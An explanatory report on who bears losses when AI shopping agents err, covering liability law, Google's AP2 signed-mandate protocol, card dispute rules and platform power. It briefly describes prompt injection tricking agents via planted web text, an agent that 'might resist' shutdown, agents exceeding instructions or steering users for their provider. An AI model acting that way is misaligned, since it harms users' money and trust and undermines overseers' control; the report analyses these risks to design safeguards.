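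Another objection was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Some members worried that strict liability would treat providers that invested in safety the same as those that did not. This worry seems exaggerated, because a careful provider's agents should cause fewer losses, so the provider should pay less even under a rule that ignores how careful it was. The more serious worry is that users might write careless instructions or stop checking what their agents do. How much that matters depends on what their checking would have achieved.

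### Who can prevent a wrong booking most cheaply?

One way to allocate a loss is to place it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to prevent such losses. All figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a provider's agents make 10 million bookings a year and choose the wrong dates in one of every 500. If each of the 20,000 bad bookings costs a user $400, users lose $8 million a year. The provider could add a program that stops a purchase if the dates on the ticket differ from those in the user's instruction. The program would cost $600,000 a year and catch 80 per cent of the errors. If users instead reviewed every booking themselves, they would catch 90 per cent, but at two minutes a review and $15 an hour, their time would be worth $5 million a year.

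| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Users review every booking | $5.0 million | $0.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Provider runs the check | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| Both | $5.6 million | $0.16 million | $5.76 million |

The provider's check gives the lowest total cost of checking and losses, even though users would catch more errors. But if users bear the losses, the provider may not install it. Each user then has a reason to spend 50 cents on a review that saves her 72 cents on average, which brings the total to $5.8 million. If the provider bears the losses, it has a reason to spend $600,000 on the check, which avoids $6.4 million in compensation. It could recover the cost of the check and the remaining compensation by charging 22 cents more per booking, which would in effect be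 the price of insurance for the user.

The result depends on the kind of mistake. If most errors occur because users write "the long weekend" when there are two long weekends, the ticket will usually match the instruction, so a check would catch few of them. If it caught only 5 per cent of errors, it would save $400,000 and cost $600,000, and the user's review would be the better precaution.

The value of a user's review also depends on the size of the loss. If a bad booking cost $4,000, reviews would be worthwhile even after the provider's check, because they would save another $14.4 million and cost $5 million. But users would have no reason to review bookings if the provider compensated them in full. They would need to bear a little over a third of each loss for a review to be worth their time. Courts can already reduce compensation when a victim's own carelessness contributed to the loss,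 which preserves some of the incentive to review.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) proposes a related test based on which party could have prevented the harm and which can afford to pay for it. These may be different companies. For example, a start-up might be able to correct its agent at little cost but be unable to compensate 20,000 families.

### Why an agent can't be disciplined like an employee

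Someone who hires a human agent can pay her a commission, check her work, and dismiss or sue her if she is disloyal. Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement all work poorly on AI agents.

A commission has no effect on software that does not seek money. Developers could try to make an agent pursue its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that commissions are supposed to solve. Incentives are also the wrong remedy in many cases. Human agents often do harm because they put their own interests first, whereas an AI agent may do harm because it is incompetent at an unfamiliar task. A bonus would not stop a customer-service agent from misunderstanding a refund policy.

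Monitoring is difficult because agents may act too quickly and too often for people to follow, and a user who checks everything has saved little work by delegating. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail too, and the damage may be greater if people have come to rely on them. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it. Fines and prison do not deter software. Switching an agent off may be expensive for a business that depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

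The law can still deter the companies behind the agents, because they care about money and reputation. Kolt therefore wants developers, deployers and users to be held responsible for harm in suitable cases. Courts might borrow a rule from agency law that makes a principal less likely to be liable for an agent's wrongs when it has less control over the agent. Kolt warns against this because the rule would reward companies for failing to control their AI agents.

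Kolt also draws on the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. Under the American Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes, unless the principal consents. AI agents do not need selfish motives to break such rules. For-profit companies build them, and an agent could, for example, use a person's holiday plans for targeted advertising.

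The proposal is to build similar duties into the design of agents and the law that governs them. An agent would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep the user's information from people who could use it against her. An agent could also be presumed disloyal unless it could explain how its action served the user. If a hotel had paid for its place at the top of the list, the agent would have to tell the mother. It could not tell the airline that she was willing to spend $5,000. She would also not have to write an instruction against every possible betrayal.

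A duty of loyalty would help less with honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a calendar has not favoured anyone over the user, so the mother would need a duty of care as well. Kolt also does not demand "single-minded loyalty", because an agent that serves only its user may harm other people. Loyalty is harder still to apply when one company supplies the agents on both sides of a negotiation. Kolt leaves open how such an agent should weigh its user's interests against the provider's and everyone else's.

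A minority of scholars would hold the agent itself responsible. The law could make it a legal person, as it does a company, and require it to have assets or insurance to pay damages. The victim would then have an obvious defendant. But an agent has no money until someone provides it, and a company that gave its agent $1,000 might limit its own liability to $1,000. Kolt cites several writers who fear that legal personhood for agents would let the people behind them escape blame. To guarantee that money is available, the law could instead require the provider to insure.

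### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has already adopted a form of strict liability that covers AI agents. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own brand on someone else's product. If a defective component makes the product defective, the component's manufacturer can also be liable, and this may include the model's developer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, also titled *Liability for defective products*.

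Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so Company Y could not use its statement that agents sometimes act unexpectedly as a defence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The manufacturer can contest both.

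It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. This "development risk defence" could matter a great deal for agents, because their failures often surprise their makers. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs, or if an agent ignored an instruction about a child's allergy and ordered food that made the child ill. The family could not claim for the flights for the wrong weekend, because it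 lost only money.

The losses in Alice's case would probably also fall outside the directive. Z is a company, and only individuals can claim. The people whose documents leaked suffered a breach of privacy and financial loss, neither of which triggers liability by itself. The directive settles several of the questions that divided IMDA's group, but the victims in the group's hypothetical would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

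ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction between harm to people and lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses their own AI agents cause. The directive's start date is also less of a barrier than it looks, because the directive treats an older agent as newly released if an update substantially modifies it.

### Innovation and consumer protection

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents have since renewed calls for such a law. The politicians who would have to pass it are divided. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never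 call it innovative".

The comparison with a charger fits when a provider could have made its agent safe and did not. It is weaker when nobody yet knows how to prevent the failure, because liability then acts more like a tax on selling agents at all. Such a tax could still be justified if the agents do more good than harm, since providers could cover the harm out of what users are willing to pay. But it would favour large companies that can survive a year of heavy losses.

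Kolt identifies a different risk to innovation. Agency law expects more care from specialists, and if courts held specialised agents to a higher standard, companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building them. Less well-funded firms would build them instead, perhaps less reliably. But the EU directive's preamble says that clearer liability will encourage people to adopt AI, and some of IMDA's group expected it to give users more confidence.

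Consumer-protection law may help with financial losses that product liability does not cover. IMDA's paper says such laws generally apply to a company whether or not it acts through an AI agent. It refers readers to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Agentic AI and consumers* for how British consumer law might apply.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging defective design, inadequate safeguards or failure to warn, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. According to the same analysis, a Californian law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred developers and users of AI systems from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm. A claimant who sues in negligence must still prove that the company was careless.

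In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney went further and argued at a conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The remark has no legal force. Such a rule would help a shopper whose agent bought a shirt after she told it only to look for one. It would do less for the mother who lost her checked bags, because she had given no instruction about bags. Even the shopper would need a reliable record of her instructions.

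## The view that signed permissions and payment rules can settle disputes

Google and several payment companies are trying to supply signed records of what users have allowed their agents to do. Supporters argue that most disputes about agents depend on a few facts: whose agent it was, what its user had allowed and what the shop offered. If every agent is traceable to a known person or firm, and every purchase carries a signed permission, they say, a bank or card network can look up those facts and decide who pays without a lawsuit.

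On this view, better evidence would resolve many of the cases that make liability law look inadequate. Card networks already handle many complaints under their own rules, and a family can usually complain through its bank for free. The networks mainly lack evidence of what the user allowed her agent to do. A signed limit can also block a bad purchase before any money moves, which is better for the family than compensation.

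### How Google's protocol records a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version dates from April 2026, according to Eco, a payments company. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

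AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent itself as a potential attacker because of prompt injection. Text planted on a web page, for example, can trick a language model into following a stranger's instructions. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this yet. Ordinary code therefore has to make every check, and the screen where the user approves a purchase can't depend on a language model.

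AP2 relies on two cryptographic tools. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. If the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which is permission to buy that basket, and a Payment Mandate, which is permission to pay for it.
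3. An approval screen shows both mandates to the user. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks that the user approved the same basket that it offered.
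6. The shop's payment processor checks that the token covers this basket and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the hash of the shop's checkout, so someone who steals the Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for something else.

The user may also want the agent to buy while she is away. The documentation's example is buying two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. In that case, she signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. When the agent has filled a basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies receive both sets of mandates and check the purchase against the limits. A company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat that limit as not met, but can ask the user to approve the purchase herself.

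| Record | Contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Permitted shops and items | User, or the agent's provider for her | Shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on price, total budget, payees, payment methods, and the date and frequency of payments | User, or the agent's provider for her | Wallet, card network, payment processor |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The shop's signed checkout | User if present, otherwise the agent | Shop |
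| Closed Payment Mandate | Payee, amount, payment method and the hash of the checkout | User if present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, card network, payment processor |

Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation, a sample mandate for a pair of trainers lasts one hour. Unless the user has allowed repeated payments, the agent must not reuse an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of its last attempt, because it could otherwise buy the same item more than once.

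Using two separate mandates also helps the user bargain. Her price ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which the shop does not normally see (though it might if it processes its own payments), so the shop's agent can't simply raise its price to the ceiling. In Proskauer's example of the £250 running shoes, the wallet would not release the money.

The agent's provider sometimes signs for the user. AP2 allows the provider to show her the mandate on its own screen and then sign with its own key. The signature is then evidence of the provider's claim that she agreed. That is adequate against a thief, but weaker in a dispute about whether the provider's software misled her.

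In a dispute, a reviewer recalculates the hash of the shop's checkout, confirms that both mandates refer to it, and matches each mandate to its receipt. The reviewer then has good evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw. A card network could compare the approved items with the complaint.

The reviewer still has to obtain the records. The shop and the agent hold the Checkout Mandate, while the payment companies hold the Payment Mandate. AP2 does not yet provide an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate. It also does not specify how long companies must keep their records or how a dispute process should use them.

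### Tying each agent to a person or firm

A signature helps only if the reviewer can tell who made it. Companies have begun to call this problem "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on their clients. Wagman says the term now means verifying whose agent is acting and what it may do. In her view, it should also mean verifying that the agent used its authority as the user intended, which is much harder.

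One existing method of identification is Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's provider signs the requests that the agent sends to a website so the site can distinguish them from those of an unknown bot. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI is asking shops to recognise these signatures. A signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not necessarily the user or the task.

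The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both launched in 2025, give approved agents payment tokens so that the network and the bank can recognise their purchases. American Express, whose scheme is called Agentic Commerce Experiences, is the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026). American Express may find this easier to offer because it issues many of its own cards, whereas Visa and Mastercard depend on thousands of banks.

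*Before we power businesses with AI agents*, by Vahtras, describes a public register that Estonia is planning. A person would receive a number that could be linked to one or more agents, and would be liable for whatever those agents did. Vahtras runs e-Residency, the Estonian programme that gives foreigners a digital identity. She proposes that an agent's authority could last for a single transaction, a working day or the length of a contract, and that the person could withdraw it without replacing their own credentials.

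The register would make it easy for the hotel to find someone to hold responsible. But Estonia's proposal makes the user liable, so the mother would bear the loss and would still need a separate claim against the provider to recover it.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill generally requires agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. However, Fortune points out that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence linking different companies' records.

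Such a chain is difficult to build because each company identifies people in its own way. The retailer may recognise the provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Fortune's article lists what a reliable chain would need:

- a link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits that apply only to that task
- links between the companies' records
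- a check before each action
- a way to detect later changes to the records

AP2 supplies much of this for payments if the shop uses it. A shop that required a mandate would have refused the order for the shirt that an agent bought after its user told it only to look. But Forter's figures suggest that most agents still buy through shops' ordinary web pages, where the shop may never ask for a mandate.

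### What the record would show about the holiday

Suppose the mother signs two open Checkout Mandates, because AP2's standard item limits don't allow one mandate to cover several purchases. She allows up to $3,000 for flights and $2,000 for a hotel, and the agent stays within both amounts. The table shows what a reviewer could learn from the record.

| What went wrong | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
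|---|---|---|
| The flights are for the wrong weekend | The flights the agent bought, and that their price was within the limit | Which weekend she asked for |
| The hotel is 40 minutes from the beach | Which hotel the agent booked and at what price | Whether the agent ignored the distance or favoured a hotel that had paid for its position |
| The fare has no checked bags | The final fare | Whether the airline first offered a fare with bags, and why the agent gave them up |
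| The fare is nonrefundable | The refund terms, if the airline included them in the checkout | Whether she would have agreed had the agent asked |

AP2's standard date limit would not have prevented the first error, because it applies to the date of payment, not the date of travel. The mother could instead have signed a list of acceptable flights, and the airline would then have had to reject any others. But the agent drafts that list, so if it misread "the long weekend", the list would contain flights for the wrong weekend, and she would have to notice before signing. The documentation requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants, which gives her a fair chance of catching the mistake.

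Developers can also add their own limits if they specify how code should test them. Wagman's example, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", would be easy to test because a fare's refund terms can be a simple field in the checkout. "Near the beach" would need an agreed distance and a reliable map, and "somewhere the children will enjoy" has no obvious test. Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract, and signing the permission doesn't solve it.

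AP2 can therefore prove that the mother authorised the spending, but not that the agent understood her or acted in her interests. Its designers make the more modest claim that limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. This family's cap is $5,000, the cost of the whole holiday.

A good record can also weaken the user's position. If the mother was present and approved the finished basket, the airline can prove that the correct screen showed her the dates. Without that record, she might have won some sympathy. Better evidence would make such disputes quicker to settle, but often in the merchant's favour.

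### Whether an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised

Her bank would still have to apply the existing rules on disputed payments, which in the United States depend on how she paid. Panellists at a November 2026 banking conference also made this point, according to PYMNTS. Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act, while debit cards and most consumer bank transfers come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

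The card networks also have rules on chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment and recovers the money from the merchant's bank. The table shows how these rules usually apply.

| Complaint | Credit card | Debit card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the account | The customer owes at most $50 | She owes at most $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days, and can owe more if she waits | She can usually recover the money if she reports it within 60 days of the statement |
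| The goods never arrived | She has a legal right to dispute the charge | She depends mainly on the network's chargeback rules | She usually has to pursue the seller |
| The agent bought the wrong thing, and the seller delivered it | Probably no remedy | Probably no remedy | Probably no remedy |

The last row depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person or agent using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A person who connects her card to an agent and tells it to shop has given it actual authority to buy something. Even if the agent goes beyond her instructions, the shop can argue that the agent had apparent authority, as with the running shoes.

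The rule for debit cards and bank transfers is stricter. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who gives her card to a relative or colleague is liable for that person's payments even if they exceed what she permitted. She stops being liable for further payments once she tells the bank that the person no longer has authority.

If courts apply this to agents, even the shopper who said "do not buy it" could have to pay for the shirt. Treating the agent as a tool does not help her either, because the payment would then be her own. The case is harder when a criminal hijacks the agent with hidden instructions. Regulation E protects a customer when a thief obtains her card details by fraud, but here the criminal never has the details and only influences software that has them.

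Kiplinger quotes Aaron Painter, the head of the identity-verification company Nametag, as saying, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." Wells Fargo told its customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

A bank's terms can't take away a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so they matter most where the law is unclear or already leaves the loss with the customer. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents onto customers. Lawyers expect litigation that will test how far consumer protection law extends to agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents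 Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Painter recommends giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance and, if something goes wrong, quickly writing to the bank and revoking the agent's access. The limited account is probably the most useful of these precautions, because it limits the customer's loss even if they have no legal claim.

British credit card users have a stronger protection under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card issuer share the merchant's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. A British family could claim from the card issuer if the hotel had falsely advertised that it was near the beach. The family could not claim this way for the flights, because the airline provided the flights it had sold.

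EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For most online payments, the approval must also be tied to a particular amount and payee. This works well when the user approves a finished basket, but an open mandate may leave the amount and payee undecided.

The EU and the UK also allow refunds of some authorised payments that go through the merchant. The customer must have agreed to the payment without knowing the exact amount, and the final amount must be more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule might help if an agent overpaid for a room, but not if it booked the wrong weekend at the expected price.

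Recent European reforms have focused on fraud. In November 2025, EU institutions provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that extends refunds to customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of bank-transfer scams. Neither change covers an AI agent's mistaken purchase when no fraud is involved.

### ChatGPT Wallet

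OpenAI avoids some of these difficulties by keeping the user present. It launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card can use it through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. This is OpenAI's second attempt at payments, after it shelved a checkout inside ChatGPT earlier in the year.

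The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), this creates a record of what she authorised. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, so a dishonest shop has less to steal.

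The approval step also makes it difficult for a user to argue later that a purchase was unauthorised. She keeps her card's existing protections for "eligible disputes", such as one over a defective item. The merchant remains responsible for delivery, returns and customer service, but neither these duties nor the card's protections clearly cover a loss like the mother's.

A shop's fraud software may also reject a legitimate purchase because it looks automated. OpenAI is working on this with fraud-prevention firms and payment providers, but Pogorelec expects merchants to do most of the adjusting. These companies all gain from solving this, since a rejected order earns them nothing, but they have less reason to agree on who should pay for a mistaken order.

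### Chip cards and private rules on losses

Wagman's main objection to leaving the rules to industry is that the AI companies, payment firms and shopping platforms writing the protocols would each prefer someone else to be liable for losses, even though they all benefit from common standards for identity and payment. Consumers, who may end up paying, have little part in the negotiations.

AP2 is consistent with her argument. Its documentation lists the user, the developer, the merchant and the payment firms as parties who might be accountable for a mistaken purchase, without assigning responsibility to any of them. AP2 provides evidence for card networks to use in setting their own rules. The banks' terms are stronger support because they assign the loss to customers.

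The history of chip cards suggests that private rules can do better. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, but American banks and shops were slow to pay for new cards and card readers. In October 2015 the main card networks changed who bore the loss when a counterfeit card was used in a shop. The loss generally fell on the shop's side if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, and on the bank if it had not issued a chip card. Wagman says this created "a powerful incentive to upgrade", and argues that losses become insurable once everyone knows who must pay them.

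A similar rule for agents could make a shop pay if it accepted an agent's order without checking a mandate, a wallet pay if it released money beyond the user's limit, and an AI provider pay if its agent bought something without a mandate. The shopper would not have to pay for the unwanted shirt. The card networks could enforce the rule against banks and, through them, against shops. The networks have no automatic power over AI providers, but providers need the networks' tokens to pay by card, so the networks could supply tokens only to providers that accept the rule.

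The chip rule was easy to apply because it depended on equipment. A bank could see whether the card had a chip and whether the shop had read it, without deciding what the customer wanted. The holiday booking would pass every equivalent test, since the mother signed the mandates, the airline checked them and the wallet stayed within the limit. A rule that penalised only missing checks would therefore leave her with the loss.

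The networks could also penalise providers for missing limits. For example, a provider whose agent could not record "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" might have to cover nonrefundable bookings that its users did not want. This would encourage providers to offer more useful mandates, just as the chip rule encouraged shops to buy new card readers. But providers would probably resist, and the networks might not insist while they are competing to handle agents' payments.

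## Two views of whether agents weaken or strengthen dominant platforms

Card networks can impose terms on an AI provider only if the provider needs the networks more than they need its business. The same condition applies to shops dealing with the agents that send them customers, and to users dealing with the companies behind their agents. Some economists hope that agents will strengthen buyers and sellers by making large marketplaces less necessary. Critics expect the companies that control the agents to become more powerful than the marketplaces are now.

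### Why people might need marketplaces less

The hopeful view starts from transaction costs, which are the time, effort and money a deal takes beyond the price. Buyers have to learn what is for sale, compare prices, negotiate, agree a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Marketplaces exist largely because they save people some of this work. A family that wants a flat by the sea could write to 200 owners, but using Airbnb is much easier, even though its fees raise the price.

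Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that agents could do this work for very little money. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. An agent could write to all 200 owners at once and bargain with each of them for months, because its time costs almost nothing. If that becomes as easy as opening one website, the family has less reason to use Airbnb and the owners have less reason to pay it. (One of the economists works for Amazon, but the paper does not speak for the company.)

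Agents could also make sellers compete harder within a marketplace. Shahidi and colleagues expect a good agent to ignore advertisements that contain no useful information. It could also stop its user from choosing an unsuitable phone contract, a mistake that phone companies now profit from. Sellers would then gain more by improving their products and less by marketing them. Switching should also get easier, since someone who stays with a mediocre tax adviser because she dreads explaining her finances again could have her agent do it.

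How much of this happens depends on which agents can deal with each other. In a "walled garden", one company gives agents to its users and decides which businesses' agents may talk to them, much as an app store decides which apps people can install. The company can keep out fraudsters, but it can also charge for entry. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, just as any browser can open any website. The hopeful view depends on something close to an open web of agents, which requires shared standards and some way to tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

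Even then, marketplaces would keep some of their uses. A travel site can settle disputes and sell insurance as well as find rooms. But if agents can easily move between travel sites, each site will find it harder to charge much for these services.

Many economists predicted that the internet would make searching so easy that shops would have to charge the same price for the same product, but this largely did not happen. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents would remove that obstacle. But sellers also learned to make their prices harder to compare, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to try this on agents too. An agent that finds exactly the right product may also lead its user to pay more for it, because no rival product suits her as well.

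### How the company behind an agent can steer its user

Critics reply that a family's agent is still an intermediary. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that a few private companies could gain extraordinary power over what people buy and read. His article draws on *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

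*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) explains how agents could strengthen dominant platforms. Intermediaries can represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. They can also serve their clients or themselves, and can set the rules or leave clients free to deal as they like. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar describe today's big platforms as self-interested go-betweens that set the rules. A platform agent is one that such a company controls and designs to serve its own interests. They expect most successful early agents to be platform agents, because platforms already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI.

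The company's most direct means of control is ranking. A search engine usually shows ten links on its first page, and the user can go on to the next. An agent usually shows only a few offers, according to an advisory opinion on AI agents by the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*). The provider decides how many. If the agent buys without asking the user, only the seller of its first choice makes a sale. Some agents are biased towards whichever offer arrives first.

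Many online sellers told the authority that they did not understand what makes an agent recommend them. OpenAI has disclosed some of the criteria ChatGPT uses to rank merchants. In September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), these included price, availability, quality and whether a merchant had enabled OpenAI's own checkout. Including the checkout in the ranking gave merchants a reason to accept OpenAI's terms, though the checkout may also have been convenient for shoppers.

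Shoppers can't easily check an agent's research either. In May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. On questions about what to buy, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87 per cent of the time but cited it in only 1 per cent of its answers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The authority cautions that its results are illustrative and not statistically significant.

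Defaults matter because many people use whatever is already on their phone or computer. Microsoft has put Copilot into its Office programs, Google has put Gemini into Android, and Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp. Several companies told the French authority that a built-in agent often has better access to the user's calendar, messages and files than an outside one. A deal with the device's maker does not always make up for these disadvantages. The French press reported that OpenAI was disappointed with ChatGPT's place in Apple's Siri, where too few people came across it.

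A company can also sell places in or beside its agent's answers. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 at $60 per thousand views, and by April the price had fallen to $25. OpenAI says that advertising does not affect the answers, and another provider told the Autorité de la concurrence the same about its own agent. The authority heard no such assurance about other commercial partnerships. It also describes a format, still in testing, in which a user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with the advertiser. She could easily mistake that conversation for her agent's own advice. Perplexity, however, abandoned its advertising tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic has said that it intends to keep Claude free of advertisements.

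The data an agent gathers across tasks makes all this more effective. Targeted advertising today relies on patterns among millions of people, and most of them ignore the ads. An agent that reads a mother's email, manages her calendar and pays her bills knows which weekend she has free and what she spent last year. Kapoor and colleagues fear that a company could use such knowledge to manipulate her individually. That knowledge also makes her less likely to switch agents, because a new one would have to learn it all again. Shops, meanwhile, can no longer see what their customers looked at before buying.

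The conflict of interest is greatest when one company owns both the agent and the marketplace. Shahidi and colleagues call a platform's own agent a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to players, and contrast it with a "bring-your-own" agent that the user takes from site to site. The platform's agent may work better on its own site because it has better data and tools, but it may never check for cheaper offers elsewhere. If a marketplace could legally shut out other agents, its customers could use only the platform's agent there.

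### What a merchant would pay to stay listed

Fees depend on how much a merchant would lose if the agent stopped recommending it. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of goods a year and keeps a margin of 20 per cent, or $200,000, after paying for the goods and their delivery. One company's agent brings in 60 per cent of the shop's sales. If the agent dropped the shop, three quarters of those sales would go elsewhere, and the rest would reach the shop some other way. The shop would lose $450,000 in sales and $90,000 in margin, so it would pay up to $90,000, or 45 per cent of its margin, to stay listed.

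The table shows how this limit changes with the shop's dependence on the agent.

| Share of sales through the agent | Share of those sales lost without it | Most the shop would pay | As a share of its margin | As a fee on sales through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | $90,000 | 45% | 15% |
| 60% | 20% | $24,000 | 12% | 4% |
| 25% | 75% | $37,500 | 18.75% | 15% |
| 5% | 75% | $7,500 | 3.75% | 15% |

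The highest fee per sale depends on how many of the agent's customers would come to the shop anyway, not on the agent's share of the shop's business. A shop that makes only 5 per cent of its sales through an agent might pay the same 15 per cent fee as one that makes 60 per cent. But the less dependent shop would lose only $7,500 by refusing, and would probably survive. The more dependent shop would have $110,000 of margin left whether it paid or refused. If its rent and wages came to $120,000, it would lose money either way.

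The actual fee would usually be lower, because the agent needs shops too. A user who asks for a particular brand will notice if her agent can't buy it. A shop that sells ordinary phone chargers is in a weaker position, since the agent can send its customers to a rival without their noticing. If all the charger shops refused to pay, the agent would have no chargers to offer, but each shop gains by staying listed while the others leave. (Competition law would probably also forbid them to agree on a boycott.)

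In January 2026, merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, learned that OpenAI's first fee would be 4 per cent of their sales through ChatGPT's checkout. They would pay this on top of Shopify's own fees, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Max Sinclair of the company Azoma.ai called the fee a bargain compared with the 8 to 15 per cent that Amazon charges sellers, as ChannelX's *OpenAI’s 4% ChatGPT checkout fee signals a shift in agentic commerce* (2026) reports. Google and Microsoft charged nothing extra for sales through their agents at the time, according to Retail Brew (2026).

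Merchants could also refuse the fee without disappearing from ChatGPT. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) says that a shop that switched off the checkout would still appear in ChatGPT's answers, with a link to its own website. It might have appeared lower if ChatGPT still used the checkout as a ranking factor. In the table's terms, most of the shop's ChatGPT customers could still find it, so OpenAI could not charge much.

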